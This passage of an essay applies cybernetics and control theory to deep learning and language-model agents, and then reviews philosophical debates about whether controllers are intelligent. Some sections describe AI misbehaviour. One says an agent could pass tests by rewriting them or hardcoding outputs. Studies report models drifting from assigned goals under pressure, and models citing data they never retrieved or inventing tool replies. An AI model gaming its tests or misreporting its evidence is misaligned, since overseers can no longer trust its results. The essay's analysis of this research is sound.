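Ma's group, whose textbook criticises existing models for being open-loop, has proposed a way to close the loop. An encoder turns a picture into a code, a decoder turns the code back into a picture, and the encoder then encodes that second picture. If the first code is 0.8 and the second is 0.6, the error is 0.2, which the system can measure without human labels. If the encoder ignored colour, a wrongly coloured copy would produce no error, so training pushes the encoder to enlarge such differences while the decoder learns to remove them. This process corrects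 errors by adjusting the weights during learning, but it doesn't revise a particular answer.

### Generated text as a loop

When a language model generates text, software adds each new token to the input and runs the network again, so earlier output affects later output. This is a closed loop, but nothing in the arrangement compares the text with a reference value.

Suppose a model adds 12, 15, 18 and 20 by writing a running total. It writes 27, then 46 by mistake instead of 45, then 66. The last addition is correct, but the loop has carried the error of 1 through to the answer. To correct it, the model would have to check the total, for instance by subtracting 20, 18 and 15 from 66. This gives 13 instead of 12, the first number in the sum, and the model could then go back and find the faulty step.

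LeCun has argued against models that generate text one token at a time on the grounds that their errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of introducing a fatal error, only 37% of 100-token answers will contain no fatal errors. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the model never repairs them. If it repaired nine in ten, the figure would rise to 90%, so the argument depends on whether models correct themselves.

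The loop can support correction. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), a transformer estimates the weights of a linear rule by writing out several steps of gradient descent. In the problem with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the correct weight is 2, the written estimates would be 1, 1.5 and 1.75. If someone replaced the 1.5 with 5, correct gradient steps would bring the estimate back to 3.5 and then 2.75. The correction comes from comparing each estimate with the examples, and the returned text only makes the estimate available for that comparison.

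The comparison can also come from outside the model. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) study models that receive their earlier answers and scores for them. They show that, under simplifying conditions, attention can combine the scored answers in the way that a standard reinforcement-learning method combines rewarded actions. The scores already identify the errors, however, so the model doesn't have to detect them itself.

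Reasoning models, which write a long draft before they answer, are a more promising case. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model had begun to stop and re-examine earlier steps after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Such training should favour this, because a model that corrects the mistakes in its draft earns the reward. A draft also allows selection in Demski's sense, since the model can write out three solutions and abandon two before it sends the reader an answer it cannot take back.

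Phrases such as "wait, let me check" are weak evidence of correction, because a model can write them without checking anything. A better experiment would change a correct number in a half-finished draft, say from 45 to 46, then let the model continue without tools or hints and see whether it returns to that step. The experiment would also need unaltered drafts, because a model that revises 90% of the wrong steps might revise 90% of the right ones too, which would mean it is redoing its work whether or not it is wrong. If it revises only 5% of the right ones, it is detecting errors.

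A correct final answer would not be enough either, because the model might get 65 for such a short sum without using the draft, and then the altered step would have made no difference. Researchers could avoid this by using problems that the model usually fails without a draft. They could also look inside the network for a signal that rises after an inserted error, then raise it artificially after a correct step. If the model then rechecked that step, the signal would have the same role as the thermostat's sensor, which reads warm in a cold room if someone holds a lit match near it.

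## Language-model agents as closed loops

A coding agent can get an error signal from the tests it runs, even if nothing inside its network acts as one. This makes the third reading of the claim about deep learning, that the deployed system is a control loop, easier to check than the second, because the loop runs through ordinary software, where anyone can see what feedback the model receives.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* writes the loop in two lines:

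c(t+1) = f(c(t), a(t), o(t))

a(t) is drawn from π(· | c(t))

Here c(t) is the context, all the text the model receives at step t. The policy π gives a probability for each possible action a(t), such as a tool call, and o(t) is the observation that comes back. The rule f produces the next context, usually by adding a(t) and o(t) to c(t).

The paper identifies the policy as the regulator, the observation as the feedback and the context as the state of the system. Treating the context as the state is awkward, because people use an agent to change a program or a web page, not its own context. The context is more like the regulator's memory. The equations also contain no reference value. A thermostat stores its target of 20 degrees separately from the temperature it measures, whereas an agent's goal is usually a few sentences near the start of the context, in the same text as everything the agent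 has done and read since.

### A failing test as the error

Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of £100 or more, and someone asks an agent to repair the program that calculates the price. The program wrongly applies the discount only to orders over £100. Three tests check orders of £50, £100 and £200, for which the correct prices are £50, £90 and £180.

1. The agent runs the tests. Two pass, and the test for £100 fails with the message "expected 90, got 100".
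2. The software around the model adds this message to the context.
3. The model writes an edit that changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to".
4. The agent runs the tests again. All three pass, and it stops.

The sensed variable is the set of test results, and the reference value is three passes. The testing software makes the comparison when it checks 100 against 90, and the model acts on the result. One part therefore measures the error and a different part acts on it, which is the condition that separated the thermostat from the marble in a bowl. As with the thermostat, the measurement can be wrong. If a programmer had typed 100 as the expected price in the second test, the agent might change a correct program until it overcharged people.

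Unlike a thermostat, an agent can often tamper with its own sensor. It could get three passes by changing the test to expect 100, or by writing a program that returns the right price for only these three orders.

The error also works differently from an error in temperature. In the heated room, the heat was the gain times the error, so one could calculate the gain at which the loop would become unstable. The coding loop has no gain. Correcting an error of £10 required changing a couple of characters, and the model could find that edit only by interpreting the message using what it had learned about programs. Calling the agent a control loop correctly describes how information flows, but leaves out the difficult part, which is how the model gets from the error to the correction.

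A loop can also be open in practice even when the software returns the results of each action to the model. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes "feedback blindness", in which the test output enters the context but the model repeats its earlier plan. A researcher could check for this by replacing the test output with a message that reports a different fault and seeing whether the model's next edit changes. If it never does, the loop is open, because the results don't affect later actions.

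### What cybernetic laws add to agent design

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* calls its programme "agent cybernetics". It takes six laws or ideas from cybernetics, matches each with a principle for designing agents, and draws engineering advice from those principles. The only one of the six it states as a numbered theorem is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a regulator needs enough distinct responses.

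| Cybernetic source | Principle for agents | What supports the principle | Example of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Each result must affect the next step | Analogy: the mathematics covers numerical errors, not messages | Reject any edit after a failed test until the model has written a diagnosis |
| Requisite variety | The agent's outputs and internal states must be as varied as its environment | A theorem, applied without its conditions | Add tools where text editing is not enough |
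| Homeostasis and ultrastability | The goal must stay stable, but the agent may revise it after repeated failure | Analogy | Restate the goal every 20 to 50 steps |
| The black box | The agent should treat what it knows about its environment as hypotheses | Analogy, and ordinary good practice | Run read-only commands before changing anything |
| Second-order cybernetics | The agent must monitor its own reasoning | Analogy | Detect repeated actions, and ask a person before a destructive command |
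| Channel capacity | The context should hold only informative text | A theorem about channels, extended by analogy | Keep a summary of a failed attempt instead of the full log |

The theorem about variety is sound, but the principle drawn from it is too strong. The principle requires the agent's outputs and its internal states each to have at least as much variety as the environment. But if a web server can fail in a thousand ways and restarting it fixes all of them, an agent that can only restart or wait can keep it running. Ashby's law allows for this because it requires less variety when many disturbances have the same effect or many outcomes are acceptable. An agent that can only edit text still can't install a missing package, but this is obvious without the law.

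The treatment of ultrastability changes Ashby's idea more seriously. His second loop changed the rule of response but kept the limits on the essential variables fixed, while the outer loop in agent cybernetics changes the limits themselves. If a thermostat couldn't get a room above 16 degrees, Ashby's method would try a new gain, while agent cybernetics could lower the setting to 16. Revising a goal is sometimes right, and the paper suggests consulting a person about it, but ultrastability doesn't support revising goals.

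The argument from channel capacity also needs the premise that actual models handle long inputs imperfectly, which doesn't follow from Shannon's theorem. More text never reduces the information available to an ideal reader, who can ignore whatever is irrelevant, so trimming the context helps only because actual models fall short of that ideal.

The paper reports no experiments testing its recommendations. It describes them as specific and falsifiable, which is fair, because one could run the same agent on the same faulty programs with and without a required diagnosis. But it also calls self-monitoring the "highest-value, lowest-cost intervention" without measuring either. It answers the objection that agent cybernetics is nothing new by saying that the theory explains why existing practices work. Explaining practices that engineers had already found by trial and error is weak support for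 the theory until it also predicts which new practices will succeed.

### Control by a model and control of a model

Much of this advice is about controlling the model so that it will control something else. *When control meets large language models* separates these two kinds of control. Engineers use language models to help design controllers or to act as controllers. People also control the model itself, steering its output by searching for better inputs, editing its weights or altering its internal values while it runs.

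The same chatbot can be the regulator in one loop and the system being regulated in another. If it sets the heater in a room, it is the regulator, and the temperature is the variable it controls. If a developer rewords its instructions until fewer than 1% of its replies are rude, the developer is the regulator, the prompt is the action and the share of rude replies is the controlled variable. Success in one role doesn't imply success in the other, so a polite chatbot may still control temperature badly.

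In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), Rasheed, Ravik and San tried the first arrangement on a real version of the heated room. Their greenhouse was an acrylic box, 50 centimetres square and 60 high, with a live plant, a 100-watt heater adjustable in steps of 5%, and an on/off fan. Software gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the target temperature and the temperatures inside and outside the box. The model replied with numerical settings for the heater and fan and a short reason for them.

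One version of the controller had only this prompt. Another could query a database of earlier experiments, and the rest could test settings on a program that predicted the temperature. All of them followed a changing target. The version with the database and one with a neural network as its predictor were the most accurate. Versions with other predictors had middling accuracy, and some versions with predictors oscillated near the target. The version with only the prompt used the fan sparingly and was nearly as accurate as the best two.

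Rasheed and colleagues then told the model to prioritize minimal fan use over accuracy. Every version used the fan less. The versions with predictors changed most, and they followed falling targets less well because the fan was the main means of cooling. An operator could therefore trade accuracy for less fan use through plain-language instructions, without redesigning the controller.

Having access to a tool didn't guarantee that the model used it sensibly. In one example the target was 30 degrees, and the predictor gave 30.08 for full heat and 28.93 for 80%. The model chose 80% because full heat might overshoot, and the summary of its evidence wrongly listed 80% as the setting closest to the target. In another example, the box had to warm from 28.4 degrees to 31, and a database query failed. The model turned the fan on, although the outside air was 22.6 degrees, and cited historical data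 it had never retrieved.

The experiment shows that a language model can act as the regulator in a loop. It is weaker evidence that a language model should be used this way, because it compares the versions only with each other and not with an ordinary controller. The version with only a prompt receives no record of past errors. If its estimate of how fast the box loses heat is wrong, the estimate will probably be wrong in the same way at the next step, which would likely produce a steady error like that of the proportional thermostat. The experiment also didn't include an open-loop run, with all the settings chosen in advance, so it doesn't measure how much of the accuracy came from feedback.

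### The harness and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

A harness is the software that runs a model repeatedly, carries out its actions and assembles its context. The same model can perform very differently in two harnesses, as results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark showed in 2026. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal by acting and watching what happens. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number human players needed.

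OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol partly to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises the history when it grows too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

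In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the newer GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on games that it doesn't publish. Its standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

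| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, come from different reasoning-effort settings. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

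The model was the same in both columns, so the difference must come from the harness. But the comparison doesn't show which part of the harness was responsible, because the adapter both preserves reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI also changed both together when it reported its July scores. Training may also matter. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes it puts them in unfamiliar conditions. A model trained to rely on written notes might lose much less.

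Both harnesses are closed loops, since they return the state of the game after each action. An open-loop player would have to submit its whole sequence of moves before seeing any result, and in a game with unknown rules it would almost certainly fail. The harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier thinking stays in the loop.

TNW's title goes too far in crediting the harness alone. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3%. The public games are not the ones in the table, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest a good harness doesn't bring every model near 100%. In the standard harness, which allows a direct comparison, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

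ARC Prize also published some of Astra's notes, which record objects, positions and rules in the model's own compact notation, along with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The notes are a world model written as text and held in the context, since the weights stay fixed during a game. In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But the games have deterministic rules and definite goals, so we can't tell from these results how well such notes would work in a messier setting.

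### Measuring whether a system pursues a goal

An agent may score high without pursuing a goal, and may score low only because it lacks some skill. Sommerhoff and Nagel looked for persistence, the tendency to compensate for disturbances. Newer measures are meant to specify more exactly what an observer should vary or count.

#### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat with reversed wires does not meet this definition on its own, because it keeps cooling a cold room. The person who installed it does, because they would have connected the wires differently if they had known about the reversal. Ashby's homeostat also meets the definition, since it changed its settings after he reversed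 a connection.

One could test a language-model agent by swapping the effects of two commands, so that "archive" deletes a file and "delete" archives it. An agent that noticed and switched commands would be adapting to the effects of its actions. As with Ashby's adaptation, this counts as a change only if the record in the context is part of the policy. Applying the definition requires an intervention or some other knowledge of what the system would do, because a fixed habit and a flexible choice can look the same while the commands work normally.

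#### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, a numerical measure of how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it is trying to make some quantity large. The prediction comes from the most random policy that achieves a given level of that quantity, so the only assumptions about the system are its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

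Suppose a system in a cold room chooses between heating and not heating, and we assume it prefers warmth. If it heats nine times out of ten, the best prediction of this kind gives heating a probability of 0.9. Compared with a prediction of 50% for each action, this gains an average of

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits per choice

A system that always heats would score 1 bit, and one that heats half the time would score zero. If someone disconnects the heater, neither action affects the temperature, so a preference for warmth no longer predicts which action the system will take. The score for temperature is then zero, even if the system always switches the heater on. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure is always zero for variables that a system can't influence.

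The measure also deals with the objection that one can invent an objective for anything, such as a bottle cap that "maximises" behaving like a bottle cap. Such objectives include the system's own actions, and an observer can exclude them by restricting the objective to other variables, such as temperature. An ordinary working thermostat would still score well, so the measure concerns how well a goal explains behaviour, not how sophisticated the system is. The measure has so far been tested only in small simulations, and applying it to the inside of a neural network is left for later work.

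#### Does it use the abilities it has?

Everyday judgements of motivation separate what people can do from what they bother to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a measure on this distinction:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model used all its relevant abilities, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to find the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if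 it always measured that well.

Random towers average 15 centimetres. If a model's towers should average 17 centimetres, given how well it can measure, but actually average 16, its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most were not fully goal-directed, and this was clearest when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, differed by far less than the likely error of about 1 centimetre.

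A model's score can differ from its success on the task. No model was perfect at planning and then building two equal towers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to full use of their abilities. GPT-4o could build a requested tower almost flawlessly, yet it did no better than the others on the whole task, so it got a lower score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

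Low scores need not reflect weak motivation, because developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, which would compete with careful measurement. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They also assume that a short task draws out a model's full ability, and they tested models that have since been superseded, in only one toy environment. They left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies. This breaks the feedback loop, because the model then acts on its own prediction instead of an observation.

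*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that its agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, but that irrelevant cues resembling goals affected its behaviour. To get evidence from inside the network, the researchers also trained probes, simple programs that try to read information about the goal from the network's internal values. A successful probe would show that the network contains this information, but showing that the agent uses it would require changing those values and seeing whether the agent's actions change to match.

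### Goal drift

An agent's reference value can be correct at the start and lose its influence later. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift and measured it in a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) to tell a model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks forced a choice between the two. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news and emails that favoured the other goal, though none directly told it to switch goals.

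The drift score compares investments with and without this pressure. If a model puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal in an undisturbed run and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. The four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and each ran with 20 random seeds. With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to limit emissions. A prompt that called the assigned goal the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

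Some of the drift under the weaker prompt may have been judgement. An email about contaminated groundwater gives a fund manager a reason to reconsider, and the prompt didn't include an instruction to ignore such things. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into these models.

A second experiment removes much of this ambiguity. The prompt instructed the model to pursue profit until the fund met a certain condition, then return to its main goal of low emissions. The longer the profit phase, the more the models drifted in the ten quarters after it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although in the hardest runs it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. Most of the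 drift across models consisted of keeping stocks they should have sold.

To test whether distance from the instructions caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same total length. Drift mostly fell well below its earlier level. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random sentences, and drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. But an agent that copies random sentences can't place an order, and the scoring counts that failure as drift. Most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers called the evidence only suggestive.

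*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models and a more explicit prompt. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model continue for ten steps from the context of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the drift and usually increased it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In the hardest version, where the inherited run included a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift.

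Many of the models that failed had identified the right goal, but they put new money into the right stocks while keeping the wrong ones. If a fund holds 100 units of the wrong stocks and puts 10 new units into the right ones each quarter, half the fund is still in the wrong stocks after ten quarters, assuming prices stay the same. A thermostat responds to the temperature of the whole room, including any cold left over from earlier, but these agents corrected their latest action without comparing the whole portfolio with the goal, although the prompt explicitly told them to include existing holdings.

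The problem depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues also had models order patients in a simulated emergency room, instructing them to put insured patients first while pressuring them to put the sickest first. Most models recovered from inherited drift there, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. In this test, a low drift score means that a model kept putting insured patients first while critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, so a low score is not obviously desirable.

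In the test most like turning a thermostat's dial, the researchers had the models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to call for low emissions without announcing the change in a new message. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. A thermostat always follows its dial because its action depends only on the setting and the temperature. In the models that didn't switch, the record of their own past actions had more influence than the new goal. Restating the new goal every few steps, as agent cybernetics recommends, might correct this, and the same experiment could test whether it does.

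## Whether an optimiser or a controller counts as intelligent

A thermostat follows a new setting more reliably than some of these agents followed a new instruction, yet hardly anyone would call the thermostat more intelligent. Intelligence evidently requires more than good control, but people disagree about whether control is part of it at all. Some conclude that deep learning can't be intelligent because it is only optimisation or control, while others consider agents intelligent because they reach goals even when things go wrong.

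### The argument from optimisation

Set out by premise, the sceptical argument is:

1. A deep-learning system only optimises, or only controls by feedback.
2. Neither optimisation nor feedback control is intelligence.
3. Therefore a deep-learning system is not intelligent.

The argument depends on the word "only". A pocket calculator moves electric charge, which is not the same as adding, but it also adds. Anyone who concludes that it doesn't add has assumed that it only moves charge.

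People usually defend the "only" by pointing out that training is optimisation. But that describes how the network came about, and the conclusion concerns what the network does. Natural selection, like training, isn't intelligent, yet it produced intelligent people. The philosopher Ned Block makes a similar point about design in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). If engineers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he writes, the intelligence it exhibits is its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if their parents worked hard to produce it.

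A system can have different true descriptions at different levels. Another defence, that a network cannot be thinking because it just multiplies numbers to keep a loss small, works only if this is false. McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) gives an example from the maintenance of a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If the system refuses to run someone's program, a technician may ask whether it "believes" that the user's quota is exhausted, or that the program has just run. The technician can often test these guesses with little knowledge of the system's internal workings, and the description in terms of transistors remains true throughout.

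This reply leaves the question open. It allows a network to be both multiplying numbers and working out a proof, but showing that it is working out a proof requires separate evidence, such as a test of whether it notices an error inserted in its draft.

The Chinese room is the best-known attempt to show that a lower-level description can settle the matter. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines sitting in a room and following English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

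If Searle is right, this applies to every program, whether or not optimisation produced it, so the fact that a system optimises adds nothing to the argument from optimisation. That argument also needs to infer that a system can't think because it runs a program, and Searle doesn't infer this. He says that people are instances of any number of computer programs and can think, but that running the programs isn't what makes them think. By the same reasoning, a system that optimises might think, though not merely because it optimises.

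*The Atom of Intelligence* accepts the conclusion about current AI but rejects the second premise, because it holds that intelligence is control. An animal's control loops are made up of its cells' control loops, and the post argues that machines need this kind of nesting, along with a physical world to control. It claims that a text predictor has no chance of becoming intelligent, and proposes instead testing whether a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar house. But it also claims that prediction and control are equivalent, because a predictor is a controller that keeps its prediction close to the incoming signal. A network learning to predict text would then already be controlling something. The remaining objection is that text predictors lack nested control loops and a body, which is more specific than "only optimisation" and easier to test.

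The sceptic can repair the argument in the same way, by naming an ability that intelligence requires and showing that a particular system lacks it. The most promising candidate is the ability to learn after training has ended. The sceptic would then need evidence about whether the system can do this, and the fact that training is optimisation would no longer matter.

### The argument from goals

The opposite argument is at least valid as it stands:

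1. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals despite disturbance.
2. Some language-model agents reach goals despite disturbance.
3. Therefore those agents are intelligent.

The second premise is true within limits. A coding agent can keep correcting a program until the tests pass, though pressure or a long history can cause an agent to stray from its goal. The first premise is a problem because it also makes a thermostat intelligent. One can accept that conclusion or add a further condition. Philosophers and computer scientists faced the same choice when they argued about whether thermostats have beliefs.

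#### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy considered an on/off thermostat that acts only when the room is a degree too cold or too hot. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it: the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK.

In his view, such an ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone to understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat was legitimate but of little use, because anyone can understand the device without it. It was more helpful when the upstairs of his own house became too hot. The upstairs thermostat might have wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have wrongly believed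 that the water was cold. The cause was a stuck valve, and both thermostats were working correctly. Talking about beliefs distinguished a false measurement from a failed action, which needs a different repair.

Searle replied that any theory attributing beliefs to thermostats is false for that reason. People's beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and he thought a "hunk of metal on the wall" wasn't a candidate for having beliefs like these. If it had beliefs, he said, mind would be everywhere, and the theory couldn't explain how minds differ from livers. He admitted that he was asserting the main point without arguing for it.

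McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that beliefs are worth ascribing to a machine only where they are the best way to express what someone knows about it, which rules out telephones and light switches. But he thought ascribing them to a thermostat could be useful. If you tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will correctly expect the furnace to go off. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a set with one member, but it would be odd to leave those numbers out.

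The comparison is a good reason for a general theory to include its simplest cases, but it doesn't meet Searle's further demand for the difference between things with minds and things without them to lie in the things themselves. Whether the child's explanation is the best one depends partly on how much the child knows about thermostats.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between the two. We adopt what he called the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has certain beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. He held that a system we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs, and that the pattern in its behaviour exists even if someone could calculate the path of every atom. He accepted the thermostat as a minimal case, but pointed out how little connects its states with temperature in particular. The same switch, attached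 to a float, would regulate the water in a tank, and "too cold" would become "too low". As a system gains more senses and more uses for what it senses, fewer interpretations fit, and Dennett saw no sharp point at which real belief begins.

Reaching goals can also be a matter of degree. A thermostat would then have a tiny amount of intelligence, which isn't a problem for this view. But calling an agent intelligent tells us very little unless we specify how many goals it can reach, and despite which disturbances.

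#### Block's machine

Block argued that a system could handle an enormous range of situations and still not be intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that a person could type in an hour in which one side always responds sensibly. The machine searches the list for conversations that begin like the present one, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Block says that this machine would respond sensibly to anything but has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to the programmers.

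This list, like a table with a row for every possible history, would be far too long for anyone to write. But Block is testing a definition, so the machine doesn't need to be practical. If intelligence were good behaviour in every possible conversation, the machine would be intelligent, however large it was.

He supports his verdict with the example of Jones, a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. This guarantees him one point out of two, which is superb for an amateur, but the result reflects only the grandmasters' skill.

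This is a convincing objection to the first premise of the argument from goals if "intelligence" means what Block means by it, the possession of thought or reason. He is much less clear about what his machine lacks. He suggests that it lacks a "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, and says he wishes he could say more.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reply that they do not care whether a system uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. They treat the Chinese room similarly. If understanding has no measurable effect on performance, it does not matter to them in practice, and if it does, a broad enough measure of performance will reflect it. Much of this disagreement is about what "intelligent" means. Block says he is not discussing the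 sense in which one person is more intelligent than another, which is closer to what Legg and Hutter want to measure.

For real systems, the size of the lookup table does matter. A language model with a few billion weights can't store every possible conversation, so if it responds well to a very wide range of remarks, it must be using a method that needs less storage than looking them up. Any single reply could still repeat something in the training text, which contains a great deal of human thought. ARC Prize tested agents on unpublished games, which rules out copying a recorded solution but not benefiting from practice on similar games.

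### Intelligence as a matter of degree

In 1991 the roboticist James Albus defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment. Appropriate action is whatever makes success more likely, and success means achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. At a minimum, a system must sense its environment, make decisions and control its actions, which a thermostat arguably does. Albus made the degree of intelligence depend on computing power, the sophistication of the system's algorithms and its stored information. But the definition includes no rule for combining these factors into a single score, or for comparing success in one environment with success in another.

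#### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter provide such a rule. Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The agent π is a rule that gives a probability for each action, based on everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

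Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A simple learner that earns half the reward in the two easier environments and nothing in the third scores 0.078, about 80 times as much.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very crude learner. The learner keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and takes that action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

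Agents that can remember and plan also tend to score higher under the formula, although neither ability is a term in it. In one of their environments, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The crude learner can't exploit this, but one that also keeps track of its previous action can. In another, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two steps, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will usually rest.

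Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. If the language had a short built-in command for the specialist's environment, that environment's complexity might fall from 10 bits to 2, and the specialist's score would rise to 0.25. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to make little difference for reasonable languages, but someone still has to decide which languages are reasonable.

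They justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person predicts 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance over many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because preferring simple explanations is a way of making predictions, and it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more. But some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight if the total is finite.

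#### Chollet's efficiency

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is not a measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system any level of skill by supplying unlimited prior knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

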